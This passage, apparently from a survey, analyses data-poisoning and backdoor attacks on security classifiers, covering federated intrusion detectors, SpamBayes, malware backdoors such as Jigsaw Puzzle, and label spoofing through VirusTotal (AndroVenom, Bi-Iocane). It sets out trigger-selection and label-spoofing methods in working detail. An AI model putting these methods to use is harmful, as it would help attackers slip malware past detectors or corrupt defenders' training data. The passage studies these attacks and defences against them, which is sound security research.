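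Now suppose the server gives every gateway equal weight and limits how far each one can move the threshold from its current global value. With a limit of 1, the attacker raises the threshold to 5.1 in the first round, and it settles at about 5.11. Kloft and Laskov's formula gives the same bound for an attacker who supplies 10% of the traffic to a running mean. The bound applies equally to the device and the gateway because the server cuts their changes to the same size.

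| Server's rule | Threshold with a compromised device | Threshold with a compromised gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.3 | Any value |
| Weights based on sample counts | 5.3, or higher if the device adds a lot of traffic | Any value |
| Equal weights, each change limited to 1 | 5.11 | 5.11 |
| Median instead of average | 5 | 5 |

The median works perfectly in this example only because the nine honest gateways agree exactly. Real sites have different traffic, so their models differ.

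A backdoor can behave differently from this threshold, because honest traffic may not contain the trigger, so training on it at the other gateways may not undo the change. Suppose those gateways return the number unchanged, while the poisoned gateway always sends 8. Averaging then only slows the attacker, and the global value rises from 5 to 5.3 after one round, 6.95 after ten and 7.87 after thirty.

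### Poisoned data and manipulated updates in recent tests

A recent experiment supports this distinction. *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026) divided a public dataset of industrial network traffic among ten simulated oilfield sites. The detector sorted traffic into one normal class and 14 attack types. The table gives the detector's macro-F1, the average F1 score across the 15 classes, after 30 rounds of plain averaging.

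| What the compromised sites did | Sites compromised | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.706 |
| Changed every label to a different class | 2 | 0.673 |
| Relabelled all attacks as normal | 2 | 0.689 |
| Planted a backdoor through their data | 2 | 0.693 |
| Reversed their updates and multiplied them by four | 2 | 0.091 |
| Sent updates of limited size designed to increase errors | 2 | 0.393 |
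| Same | 3 | 0.046 |

False labels at two sites did little damage, but reversed updates from two sites ruined the detector, partly because those updates were multiplied by −4. If all ten sites had computed the same update, the two altered copies would have exactly cancelled the other eight, and the model would have learned nothing.

But the poisoned data was enough to create a backdoor, even though the two sites didn't scale their updates. They added a trigger to half of their attack samples and relabelled those samples as normal. Afterwards, the global model classified essentially every attack with the trigger as normal. According to the drone study, however, a backdoor's effect is diluted unless the attacker scales the update. The outcome probably depends on how many participants the attacker controls and on whether honest data counteracts the trigger.

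Under a rule that rejected updates above a certain size, tripling the size of the backdoor update reduced its success from 100% to about 90%, perhaps because the server rejected some of the larger updates. The limit was also too loose to stop the attackers who stayed just below it. With three such sites, the detector's score was 0.039, no better than with plain averaging. A much tighter limit, combined with a check on each update's direction, rejected 43.5% of honest updates.

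These results fit the pattern that *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, found in the literature. Attackers who manipulate updates mostly try to damage the whole model, while those who poison data typically aim for particular mistakes. False labels can still cause general damage if enough participants use them. In *FedMADE* (2024), a detector built by plain averaging recognised only 23% of benign traffic when 35% of the participating devices supplied false labels. By contrast, *BRFID* (2026) found that one of three participants could flip 60% of its labels without noticeably harming the shared detector, although that participant's own accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%. The server in *BRFID* combined decision trees instead of averaging models, so the result may not apply to FedAvg.

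In all three experiments, the compromised participant changed its own labels, which an infected device behind an honest gateway couldn't do. The experiments therefore measure the difference between poisoned data and manipulated updates, but they don't directly compare a compromised device with a compromised gateway.

*Entente* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that looks for unusual connections between machines in several parts of an organisation. Its threat model includes both an attacker who uses compromised machines to create misleading traffic and one who takes over a participant and manipulates its updates. The experiment, however, tested only a combined attack in which one malicious participant added malicious connections to its own logs after collection and scaled up its updates.

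With four participants and no limit on update size, 11.4% of the malicious connections evaded detection when the attacker multiplied its updates by 5. This rose to 40.6% at a factor of 25 with twice the chance of adding each connection. At a factor of 100, training failed, which a defender would notice immediately. With a size limit, the evasion rate was 9.3% at every strength of attack, so some or all of those connections might have evaded detection without any poisoning. Xu and colleagues don't report the rate for an unpoisoned detector.

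## Public submissions that receive correct labels

An attacker with no machine inside the victim's network can still email the victim or upload files to a service that the victim collects training data from. Even if the victim labels all spam as "spam" and all harmless programs as "benign", the attacker chooses what else the submitted samples contain, and the model learns from that content too.

### Ordinary words in real spam

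Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. Their attacker can write anything in the body of an email but can't choose its headers. Every attack email is correctly labeled "spam" in the training set but contains words that people use in legitimate mail.

SpamBayes gives each word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). If a word appears in a share *a* of the spam and a share *b* of the legitimate mail, its raw score is

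*P* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A word that has appeared only a few times is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a default value *x*:

*f* = (*kx* + *nP*) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training emails that contain the word, and *k* is the weight given to the default. The filter then uses a standard statistical test to combine the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in a message. It labels the message legitimate if the combined score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise.

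Suppose the training set has 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, with *x* = 0.5 and *k* = 1. The word "meeting" appears in 50 legitimate emails and 2 spam emails. "Hartley", the name of a supplier, appears in 5 legitimate emails and no spam. The attacker sends 20 spam emails that contain both words. These emails make up about 1% of the new training set.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "meeting" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
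| Score of "Hartley" | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Score of a message with both words | 0.02 (legitimate) | 0.57 (unsure) |

The score for the supplier's name changes much more because only five legitimate emails counteract the attack. A message whose only informative words are four rare ones like "Hartley" would score 0.92, so the filter would treat it as spam.

### Blocking all mail or one message

Each word's score depends only on how often it appears, so adding more words to an attack email never weakens the attack. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's correspondence can therefore put a whole dictionary into every email. Nelson and colleagues tested this availability attack on a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. At that error rate, most users would gain nothing by keeping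 the filter on, and turning it off would let all the spam through.

The 36% result came from a list of 90,000 words common in online discussion groups. An English dictionary of about 98,600 words did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people use in real emails.

The 1% budget understates how much the attacker has to send. In a version with 204 attack emails, about 2% of the messages, the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the other 10,000 emails combined. A filter that limited how many words it learned from each message might have resisted the attack much better.

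The targeted version, which resembles Cinà and colleagues' competitor example, needs much shorter emails because the attacker only has to guess the words in a particular future message, such as a rival's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues tested it on a 5,000-email inbox with 20 legitimate emails as targets. With 300 attack emails and 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. An attacker who knew most of the words could keep the target out of the inbox about 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed, the rate was 32%. Nelson and colleagues describe 300 emails as 16% of the training set, but 300 is 6% of a 5,000-email inbox.

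Both attacks require the victim to train on the attacker's mail, which happens automatically if an organisation retrains on everything it receives. If users share a filter, the damage affects all of them. SpamBayes relied entirely on word scores. The attacks would probably do less damage to filters of the time that combined a learned component with other checks, such as SpamAssassin.

Spammers showed little sign of using the method at the time. Mason (2008) said in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that a very similar attack had been public since 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it. A spammer gains from the untargeted attack only if the victim gives up on the filter, and other spammers whose mail then gets through benefit just as much.

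### Misleading a worm-signature generator

Newsome, Karp and Song described similar attacks in *Paragraph* (2006), two years before the SpamBayes paper. They studied Polygraph, a system that automatically generates rules, called signatures, for blocking worms (programs that spread from machine to machine). Polygraph collects suspicious network traffic and builds signatures from features that the malicious samples share.

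An attacker can add unnecessary features to a worm, which Newsome and colleagues called a red herring attack. Suppose every captured copy contains string A, which the worm needs to work, and strings B and C, which it doesn't. A signature generator that requires all the shared strings writes the rule "A and B and C". The attacker then releases copies that contain only A, and the rule misses them. The captured samples really were worms, so the attacker needed no false labels. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the red herring work as the first to suggest that an attacker could cause such failures without controlling labels. The attacker must control the later worm, as in a backdoor attack, but evades detection by leaving a pattern out instead of adding one.

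Newsome and colleagues also proposed adding features of normal traffic to the worm, so that the system would later block normal traffic. The SpamBayes attack uses a similar idea. Nelson and colleagues point out that Newsome and colleagues did not test their version on a real system.

Chung and Mok's attack on another generator, Autograph, also made the system block normal traffic, but it is closer to label spoofing. The attacker's machine first behaves suspiciously and then sends traffic that resembles legitimate traffic. Autograph wrongly labels that traffic as suspicious because of where it came from.

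### A backdoor through shared threat feeds

The backdoor for traffic classifiers in the previous section extends an attack on malware detectors that Severi and colleagues presented in 2021. Security companies train on tens or hundreds of millions of files, many of them from threat feeds, which are public scanning services such as VirusTotal. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless programs and uploads them, and the antivirus engines correctly label them benign. After a company trains on these files, the attacker adds the same trigger to malware.

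The attacker's main problem is choosing the trigger, a set of features and a value for each. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature influences a decision. For a given file, a positive SHAP value means the feature pushed the detector towards "malicious", and a negative one means it pushed the detector towards "benign".

In one strategy, the attacker picks each feature and value independently. They sum the absolute SHAP values for each feature and keep the features with the largest totals. For each feature, they then choose either the rarest value in the data or a fairly common value that has little influence in either direction. Few other files contradict the association the model learns between these values and the poisoned samples' label. But once three or four features are set this way, no real file has the same combination, so the poisoned files stand out.

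The other strategy looks for a combination that already exists in harmless software:

1. The attacker finds the feature that pushes files most strongly towards "benign" overall.
2. They choose a common value of that feature that also points towards "benign".
3. They set aside every file that doesn't have this value.
4. They repeat these steps on the remaining files until the trigger has enough features.

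Even with 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real files usually matched a trigger chosen this way.

Severi and colleagues first tested an attacker who could change any feature of a Windows program. The training set had 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious, and each file had 2,351 features. They attacked gradient-boosted decision trees and a neural network, and their results counted only malware that the clean model had detected.

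An eight-feature trigger and 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) reduced the trees' detection of malware with the trigger to less than 3%. With 1,500 poisoned files, the best attack still got more than half of that malware past the trees. The neural network was harder to attack and needed a larger trigger. With 1% of the training set poisoned, the best attack reduced its detection to about 5% using 32 features and to under 1% using 128. Neither model became noticeably worse at classifying ordinary files.

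### The loss when real files have to work

Most of those features are impractical to set in a real program. The detector computes all but 35 of them with a hash function, which scrambles many properties of the file into a fixed set of numbers, so an attacker can't easily work backwards from the desired values to a file. Many of the remaining 35 depend on one another. Severi and colleagues ended up with 17 features that their software could change independently.

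The table shows what this did to the attack on the decision trees. The budget is 1% in every row.

| Attacker | Malware with the trigger that the detector still caught |
|---|---|
| Can change any feature | Under 3% |
| Can change 17 features and has full access to the model | 56% |
| Can change 17 features and can only query the model | 45% |
| Can change 17 features and uses a different type of model as a surrogate | 55% |
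| Same, with 20% of the training data and a trigger common in harmless files | About 89% |

The query-only attacker should not do better than the one with full access, and the paper describes it as slightly weaker. The 56% comes from a separate test of defences, so differences of about ten percentage points may be due to variation between experiments. The gap between the first row and the rest is much larger. Restricting the attacker to realistic changes reduced the chance of success from almost certain to roughly even. Doubling the budget to 12,000 files brought the trees' detection rate back down to about what it was under the unrestricted attack.

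The least conspicuous trigger, a combination common in harmless software, was also much weaker. When an attacker with full access used it, the trees still detected 83% of the malware that contained it.

Severi and colleagues checked whether the altered programs worked by running samples of 100 harmless and 100 malicious files, once for each model's trigger. They couldn't add the trigger to every file, mostly because some were larger than the file size the trigger required. All the harmless files they could alter kept their benign label, including when two commercial antivirus products scanned them. Only 61% to 66% of the altered malware still behaved maliciously. Overall, they estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless files in a feed but only 47% of the malware. An attacker who writes new malware could avoid some of these failures by designing it around the trigger.

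The attack also worked on other file types. For PDF files, a budget of 1.5% cut detection of malicious files with the trigger to 21% on average, although the dataset had only 10,000 files and smaller budgets gave erratic results. On the Drebin Android data, where the attacker could only add permissions and hardware requirements, a 2% budget cut detection to 43%.

### Jigsaw Puzzle

The backdoors described so far let through any malware that contains the trigger, including malware by other authors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, argue that a malware author has no reason to help competitors and that a backdoor this broad is easier to find. They tested the least conspicuous version of Severi and colleagues' attack against MNTD, a defence that trains thousands of clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. MNTD scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is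 perfect detection.

Jigsaw Puzzle is designed to protect only one family of malware, meaning programs that share code or an author. Its trigger changes the verdict only in combination with features the family already has. To find such a trigger, the attacker alternates between two steps on their own computer. First, they adjust the trigger so that their surrogate classifies their own malware as harmless when it carries the trigger, but still detects other malware that carries it. Then they retrain the surrogate on harmless apps with the adjusted trigger. After many rounds, they submit harmless apps that contain the final trigger.

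Yang and colleagues tested this on about 150,000 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, using a small neural network as the detector. The attacker could poison 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. Across ten malware families, between 74% and 98% of the attacker's own malware got past the detector. Between 9% and 66% of other malware with the same trigger also did, so the backdoor was not always very selective. It was least selective for families that closely resembled other malware.

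To build real apps, Yang and colleagues copied working pieces of code from harmless apps into the poisoned apps and the malware. This limited them to 2,171 of the detector's 10,000 features, and each piece of code could also change features the attacker didn't intend to. The attack was somewhat weaker but still worked on the three malware families they tried.

| Family | Own malware that passed, features only | Other malware that passed, features only | Own malware that passed, real code | Other malware that passed, real code |
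|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 98% | 23% | 93% | 13% |
| Leadbolt | 93% | 9% | 79% | 4% |
| Tencentprotect | 95% | 50% | 92% | 42% |

MNTD did little better than guessing against these backdoors. Part of the difference from the older attack could be due to the poisoning rate, which was 4% for the older backdoors and between 0.1% and 0.2% for these.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's exact data or model. When the attacker had a random 20% of the training set, at least 78% of their malware evaded detection for all three families. With 10%, the success rate fell to 49% for Tencentprotect but stayed at 75% or higher for the other two. A surrogate model of a different size from the victim's worked about as well as an identical one.

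### Newer data and detectors

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated Severi and colleagues' attack on decision trees with files from EMBER 2018 and EMBER2024. They restricted the trigger to 17 features on EMBER 2018 and 19 on EMBER2024, with a 1% poisoning budget, and compared random harmless files with harmless files that resemble malware. The last column shows how much of the poison in EMBER2024 the anomaly detector Isolation Forest found when the attacker used malware-like files.

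| Trigger values | Success with random files, 2018 | Success with random files, 2024 | Success with malware-like files, 2018 | Success with malware-like files, 2024 | Poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 78% | 16% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Fairly common, with little influence | 70% | 15% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Found together in harmless files | 47% | 7% | 87% | 72% | 3% |
| Little influence and found together | 29% | 11% | 79% | 99% | 10% |

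On the newer data, the original attack mostly failed when it used random harmless files, because the detector could already recognise those files without the trigger. The detector gives the trigger more weight when a file looks malicious but has the label "benign", since the trigger is then one of the few things that can explain the label.

Severi and colleagues' strongest triggers were easy to find, and their inconspicuous one was weak. The last row of the table suggests that an attacker may avoid this tradeoff. But Utomo and colleagues changed only the features and did not build working programs, so a real attacker may not achieve the 99% figures.

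Another problem is that antivirus engines may also flag malware-like files. Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RAMP* with real Windows programs. They attacked two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of features. The defender had already trained the networks and was updating them on 32,000 newer files. Before the update, the attacker could query the detector and used its scores to alter harmless programs until the detector scored them as suspicious.

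With a poisoning budget of 1%, or 320 files, a trigger in ordinary harmless programs got only about 5% of malware past the first network. The same trigger in the altered programs got 65% or 73% through, depending on how Xin and colleagues had altered them. Against the second network, using altered programs raised the success rate only from about 10% to 14%. A more elaborate trigger got over 99% of malware past this network, but some of that may have been evasion rather than poisoning, because its designers had built it to fool detectors and Xin and colleagues counted all malware that passed.

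Xin and colleagues submitted 100 poisoned programs of each kind to VirusTotal. Only one in each group received five or more detections, the level at which EMBER2024 labels a file malicious. The researchers take this as evidence that the labels would mostly stay benign, but EMBER2024 counts a file as benign only if no product flags it. The files had about 0.5 detections on average, so up to almost half of them could have had at least one. The defender would have treated most of those as unclear and dropped them from the training set. An attacker might therefore need to submit nearly twice the budgeted number of files to get enough of them into the training set.

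Some defenders combine a malware classifier with a drift detector, which looks for files unlike the training data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), adding more poisoned samples sometimes reduced the attack's overall success against the two systems together. The drift detectors in these tests learn a compressed representation of each file from which they must be able to reconstruct its features. When there were many poisoned samples, there was too little space near the centre of the benign files to keep them distinct, so the detectors learned to place files with the trigger farther away, where they looked less like normal benign software.

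### What the attacker needs instead of label control

An attacker who doesn't control the labels first needs the victim to accept the samples. A spam filter that trains on all incoming mail may accept a spammer's messages automatically. Someone who uploads programs must get them past filters such as EMBER2024's near-duplicate rule, so they need many different harmless programs. If the attack works only with programs that resemble malware, the attacker has fewer to choose from, and more of them may fail the antivirus check.

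The accepted samples also need enough influence on the model. In the SpamBayes attack, each email gains influence by containing tens of thousands of words. In the malware attacks, a sample has more influence if its trigger values are rare or if the rest of the file looks malicious. Both methods can make the poison easier to notice.

If a large security company trains on ten million files, an attacker would need to submit 10,000 programs to reach even the 0.1% used in Jigsaw Puzzle. The company may also add its own vetted files, which would reduce the attacker's share. The attacker might need far fewer programs if the count matters more than the percentage, as it did for Souly and colleagues' language models. Severi, Yang, Utomo, Xin and their colleagues did not vary the size of the training set on its own, so their results don't show which matters more.

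A backdoor also requires the attacker to control the malicious file used later, because they have to add the trigger to it without breaking the malware. The SpamBayes attacks target messages that other people write, so the attacker doesn't need this control but does have to predict the words in those messages.

Retraining over time may be the hardest part of the attack to predict. Yang and colleagues mixed apps from different months to keep changes in malware from affecting their results, and Xin and colleagues tested only one update. In a separate test on three families, Yang and colleagues added about two thirds of the attacker's own malware to the training set, correctly labelled malicious and without the trigger. At least 88% of each family's malware still got through when it carried the trigger. A harder test would add correctly labelled malware that contains the trigger. Once the attacker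 starts using the backdoor, other products may catch some of that malware and label it malicious in the same feeds. The victim's next model would then learn from examples that link the trigger to malware, which would probably weaken the backdoor.

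## Public submissions that receive wrong labels

An outsider can't write labels into a company's training database. But if the company gets its labels from antivirus engines, another model or user reports, the outsider may be able to work out how that source reaches its verdicts and submit samples that it will mislabel. This is called label spoofing, and it gives outsiders some of the control over labels that they lack in a clean-label attack.

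Label spoofing works best when the labeller and the detector examine different things. Antivirus engines often search a file for a short pattern taken from known malware, while a learned detector usually summarises the whole file. By adding or removing only the pattern, an attacker can change the label and leave the detector's features almost unchanged.

In the small malware detector from earlier, the attacker needed two files if they could choose the labels, but five if a labeller judged each file by its score. Suppose the labeller looks for a pattern that has no effect on the score. The attacker can remove the pattern from two malicious files that score 10. The labeller then marks both as benign, and the midpoint rises from 5 to 6.6, just as if the attacker had chosen the labels. The attacker could instead add the pattern to two benign files that score 3. The labeller then marks both as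 malicious, which lowers the malicious average to 6 and the midpoint to 4. The detector now flags harmless files that score 4.5.

### How scan results become labels

VirusTotal reports what each antivirus engine found in a file and leaves the user to decide whether the file is malicious. *MASCOT* (2025), which presents a dataset of malware source code, describes parsing these reports as the mainstream way to label malware. But there is no standard rule for interpreting them. *Maat* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2020) describes one Android dataset that counted an app as malicious if a single engine flagged it, a study that required four engines, and another dataset that required half of all engines. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and benign if none do.

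A low threshold for "malicious" makes it easier to get a harmless file labelled malicious. Getting malware labelled benign is harder, because under a rule like EMBER2024's every engine has to miss it. A defender could raise the threshold, but labels might then be less accurate even without an attack. On 100 Android apps from 2019 that Salem and colleagues labelled by hand, thresholds of three or four engines gave more accurate labels than thresholds of one engine or half the engines.

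A spoofed label may also not last, because engines revise their verdicts. Salem and colleagues found an app that no engine flagged in 2013, but 17 did in 2018 and 10 did in 2019. EMBER2024's rule of waiting at least 30 days before the labelling scan gives engines some time to correct a mistake.

### Harmless apps that engines call malware

Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, tested label spoofing on Android apps. Their attack, AndroVenom, works as follows:

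1. The attacker chooses a small file that many antivirus engines already recognise as malicious.
2. They place it among a harmless app's images and other resources, where it does nothing. Many Android detectors ignore this part of an app when they compute features.
3. They rebuild the app and upload it to VirusTotal.
4. The engines recognise the added file and flag the whole app.
5. A defender collects the app, labels it malicious and trains on it. The detector sees only the features of a harmless app with the label "malicious".

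Lan and colleagues added a file to each of 160 apps and uploaded the apps to VirusTotal. Engines flagged all of them, with an average of 13 out of 62 engines flagging each app. As a control, they also submitted 20,284 apps rebuilt with nothing added, and no engine flagged any, so the added file must have caused the detections.

Thirteen detections are enough to label the app malicious under every rule above except the one that requires half the engines. EMBER2024 counts only unrelated products, so some of the 13 might not count, but 13 is well above its threshold. The attacker can also influence which malware family a defender assigns the app to, because the engines' reports consistently indicated the family of the added file.

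The attacker needs to know a part of the app that the detector ignores. If the defender also computed features from the app's resources, the detector could learn to associate the label with the added file, and would probably associate it less with the rest of the app.

### How much the wrong labels damage different detectors

Lan and colleagues simulated the poisoning to avoid filling VirusTotal with fake malware. They relabelled randomly chosen benign apps as malicious in a training set of about 33,000 apps, half of them benign. Of the five detectors, three used Drebin's features, one used MaMaDroid, which summarises the order in which an app calls system functions, and one used MalScan, which summarises how the app's functions call one another. The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught with its false alarm rate fixed at 1% or 0.1%.

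| Detector | 1% false alarms, no poison | 1% false alarms, 10% poison | 0.1% false alarms, no poison | 0.1% false alarms, 1% poison | 0.1% false alarms, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, boosted trees | 96.5% | 94.1% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, linear model | 92.4% | 74.6% | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin, neural network | 90.3% | 56.6% | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 85.8% | 83.5% | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
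| MalScan, random forest | 88.4% | 86.4% | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the three detectors built from decision trees each lost only two or three percentage points with 10% poison, but the neural network lost 34. The boosted trees and the neural network used the same features, so features can't explain the gap between them. With 1% poison, no detector lost more than about two points at that false alarm rate.

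The losses are larger at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but also more uncertain. The test set contained about 4,150 benign apps, so the threshold depended on roughly four of them. The neural network's results varied between runs by about as much as 1% poison reduced them.

A 10% poisoning rate also means 3,287 apps, or about a fifth of the benign apps in the training set. An outsider would have to build and upload at least that many, and the defender would have to collect them all. AndroVenom's availability attack therefore seems practical mainly against a defender with a small dataset or a fragile model.

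### Turning one app into a false alarm

A targeted attack needs far fewer samples. Lan and colleagues tried to make the detectors flag the TikTok app by adding slightly altered copies of it to the training data, all labelled malicious. With five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, four of the five detectors flagged the genuine app every time at a 1% false alarm rate, and the fifth, a neural network, did so 80% of the time. The detectors caught about as much malware as before.

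At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the results depended on the detector:

- The linear model never flagged the app, even with 1,000 copies.
- The boosted trees never flagged it with five copies, but did so 80% of the time with 100.
- The neural network flagged it between 20% and 60% of the time, and adding more copies did not consistently help.
- The two random forests flagged it 90% and 80% of the time with only five copies.

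Lan and colleagues made these copies only in feature space, by changing one entry per copy in the app's list of features. A real attacker would have to rebuild the app with extra code that never runs but that the detector's software still counts. The attacker would also have to spoof the label of every copy, which Lan and colleagues assumed was possible.

The copies would then have to get into the training set. A near-duplicate rule like EMBER2024's could drop most copies that arrive in the same week. A popular app may also already be in the training set with its correct label, which would counteract some of the poison. Rebuilding an app destroys the developer's digital signature, so, as Lan and colleagues point out, an antivirus company could exempt apps that still have the original signature. The attack is therefore more plausible against a small developer's app that no one has exempted.

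Lan and colleagues tried one defence, which checks whether a training sample's label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours. It failed against 100 copies. At a 1% false alarm rate, every detector still flagged the app at least 90% of the time. The copies are one another's nearest neighbours, so their wrong labels agree. The defence also harmed detectors trained on clean data. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it cut the share of malware that the MalScan detector caught from 67% to less than 20%.

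### Changing labels in both directions

AndroVenom can only make harmless apps look malicious. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bi-Iocane, an attack that also tries to get malware labelled benign. It targets Windows programs and doesn't depend on the detector ignoring part of the file.

The attacker repeatedly alters and rescans a piece of malware until they find the few bytes that an engine's verdict depends on. Overwriting those bytes can make the engine miss the malware. Copying them into a harmless program, along with some of the bytes around them, can make the engine flag it. Either change affects well under 1% of the file, so the features a learned detector uses stay almost the same. The attacker then makes many slightly different copies of the altered file and uploads them.

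The copies don't have to run, because they are only used as training data. This avoids a problem in Severi and colleagues' backdoor attack, where over a third of the altered malware stopped working. The attacker also doesn't have to modify the target, because the detector learns the wrong label for files that closely resemble it.

The method got an average of 91% of malware past 13 antivirus engines tested one at a time. It also found patterns that made ten of the engines flag an average of 86% of harmless programs. It found no usable patterns for the other three, and counting those as 0% lowers that average to 66%.

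To test the poisoning, Yang, Wang and colleagues combined the 13 engines into one labeller, which marked a file benign only if every engine passed it. They trained eight detectors on about 169,000 programs. Some detectors used lists of features like EMBER's, while others used raw bytes, sequences of instructions, graphs of the program's structure or images made from the file. The targets were 30 pieces of malware and 30 harmless programs that the clean detectors classified correctly.

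| Poisoned samples per target | Share of training data per target | Malware targets that passed | Harmless targets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 54% | 58% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 70% | 71% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 84% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 85% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 97% | 88% |

With 100 poisoned samples per target, the attack succeeded 92.08% of the time on average. The samples for one target made up about 0.06% of the training set, but the researchers poisoned the data for all 60 targets at once, which brought the total to 3.7%. They also tested two targets separately, a piece of ransomware and a component of an antivirus product. In both tests, 100 samples were enough to fool all eight detectors, which suggests that 0.06% is realistic for a single target. The poisoned detectors' average F1 score on ordinary files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

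### Why VirusTotal is easier to fool in one direction

Yang, Wang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered files of each kind to VirusTotal, where about 70 engines scan each file.

| Files | Average detections before | Average detections after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless programs | 0 | 25.9 |
| Malware | 52.4 | 29.4 |

Most rules would now label the harmless programs malicious. The malware lost nearly half its detections, but the remaining 29 are still far too many for a benign label. EMBER2024's rule would label both sets of files malicious. Even a rule that required detections from half the engines to label a file malicious might not help the attacker, because a careful defender would discard a file with 29 detections as unclear rather than treat it as benign.

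The VirusTotal test therefore supports only half of the poisoning result. An attacker can probably make a defender that relies on VirusTotal train on harmless files labelled malicious, but Yang, Wang and colleagues did not get malware labelled benign on VirusTotal. The 97% success rate for malware comes from a labeller whose 13 engines the attacker could freely use to scan files.

By one estimate, an attacker could alter malware to evade all 70 or so engines on VirusTotal while changing only a tiny part of the file. This assumes that the attacker can probe each engine separately. In tests, finding one critical byte took about 19 scans per engine, and VirusTotal limits how many files a user can submit. The altered file also has to stay undetected until the defender records its label.

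A defender who takes labels from a single antivirus product is more vulnerable. When Yang, Wang and colleagues took labels from only one widely used product, 100 samples per target produced the wrong verdict on 98% of targets, in both directions.

### Getting the spoofed samples collected

All these success rates are for a defender who collects every poisoned sample. The samples for one target are near-copies of the same file, which near-duplicate filters are designed to remove. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend such filters but did not test the attack against one.

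Because EMBER2024's filter works week by week, an attacker might get one copy through each week. At that rate, placing 100 copies would take nearly two years. Placing five would take five weeks, and the attack would succeed a little over half the time if the test results applied here. The attacker could also make the copies less alike, but then their features would be less similar to the target's and each copy would have less effect.

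Yang, Wang and colleagues tested six published defences against poisoning. Five remove the most suspicious 5% of each class before training, and the other trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. With labels from 13 engines and 100 samples per target, the attack still succeeded between 82% and 87% of the time, compared with 92% without a defence. The filters removed more files than the attacker had added, so they could have removed all the poison if they had ranked it as the most suspicious. They are designed to detect samples that stand out from the rest of their class, but the poison samples look like ordinary programs with the wrong label.

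One filter reduced the attack's success rate against an image-based detector from 100% to 55%, but it made little difference for several other detectors.

### When another model supplies the labels

Some defenders use existing models to label new files. The labeller and the detector may use similar features, so the attacker can't easily change one verdict without affecting the other. But models can miss the same malware, so an attacker who finds a malicious file that one model misses may get a benign label for it from another.

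This is the situation in the experiment by Dolejš and colleagues described earlier. A 2.85% share of malware labelled benign reduced the proportion of malware the detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%, but correct labels removed the harm.

The most damaging files were barely disguised. The attacker had only added a couple of entries to the list of outside functions that each program uses. This change got just 2.9% of previously detected malware past the attacker's surrogate, which already missed about 30% of the malware before any alteration. Most of the poison was therefore probably malware that needed no disguise. More heavily altered files made up a larger share of the training data, between 5.2% and 6.7%, but the detector trained on them still caught at least 93% of malware.

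It is unclear how much the detector's ability to recognize malicious files declined, because its threshold for calling a file malicious also rose, from 0.60 to 0.79. A standard measure of ranking quality, on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.9922 to 0.9918, so the higher threshold alone could account for much of the loss.

Dolejš and colleagues aimed for a low false alarm rate when they trained the detector, which may explain how the poison moved the threshold. If the data they used to set the threshold included malware labelled benign, each detection of that malware would have looked like a false alarm, and they would have had to raise the threshold to avoid it. In that case, a defender could undo much of the damage by setting the threshold on a small collection of trusted files. Although the poisoned detector raised fewer false alarms, it would make more mistakes overall in a test with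 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files, about 149 compared with 85 for the original.

For AndroVenom's availability results, Lan and colleagues reset the threshold after poisoning to keep the false alarm rate the same, so a moved threshold can't explain the malware that their detectors missed.

Dolejš and colleagues' filter uses three models, which separately examine a file's byte statistics, strings and libraries, and structure. Together they blocked 95.6% of the poisoned files. The structural model alone blocked 94.2%, so the other two added little. But these figures are for the most heavily altered files, which did much less harm than the lightly altered ones. Dolejš and colleagues report that the structural model also detects lighter changes easily, but they give no blocking rate for the lightly altered files.

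### How often the labeller has to be wrong

A labeller will usually label some of the attacker's files correctly, and those files can help the defender. Košťál and Jureček (2026) measured this tradeoff in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They used automatic tools to disguise malware and added it to a detector's training data in amounts from 0.1% to 20%. For each amount, they varied the share of the added files labelled benign from none to all. They then tested the retrained detector on other malware disguised with the same tools.

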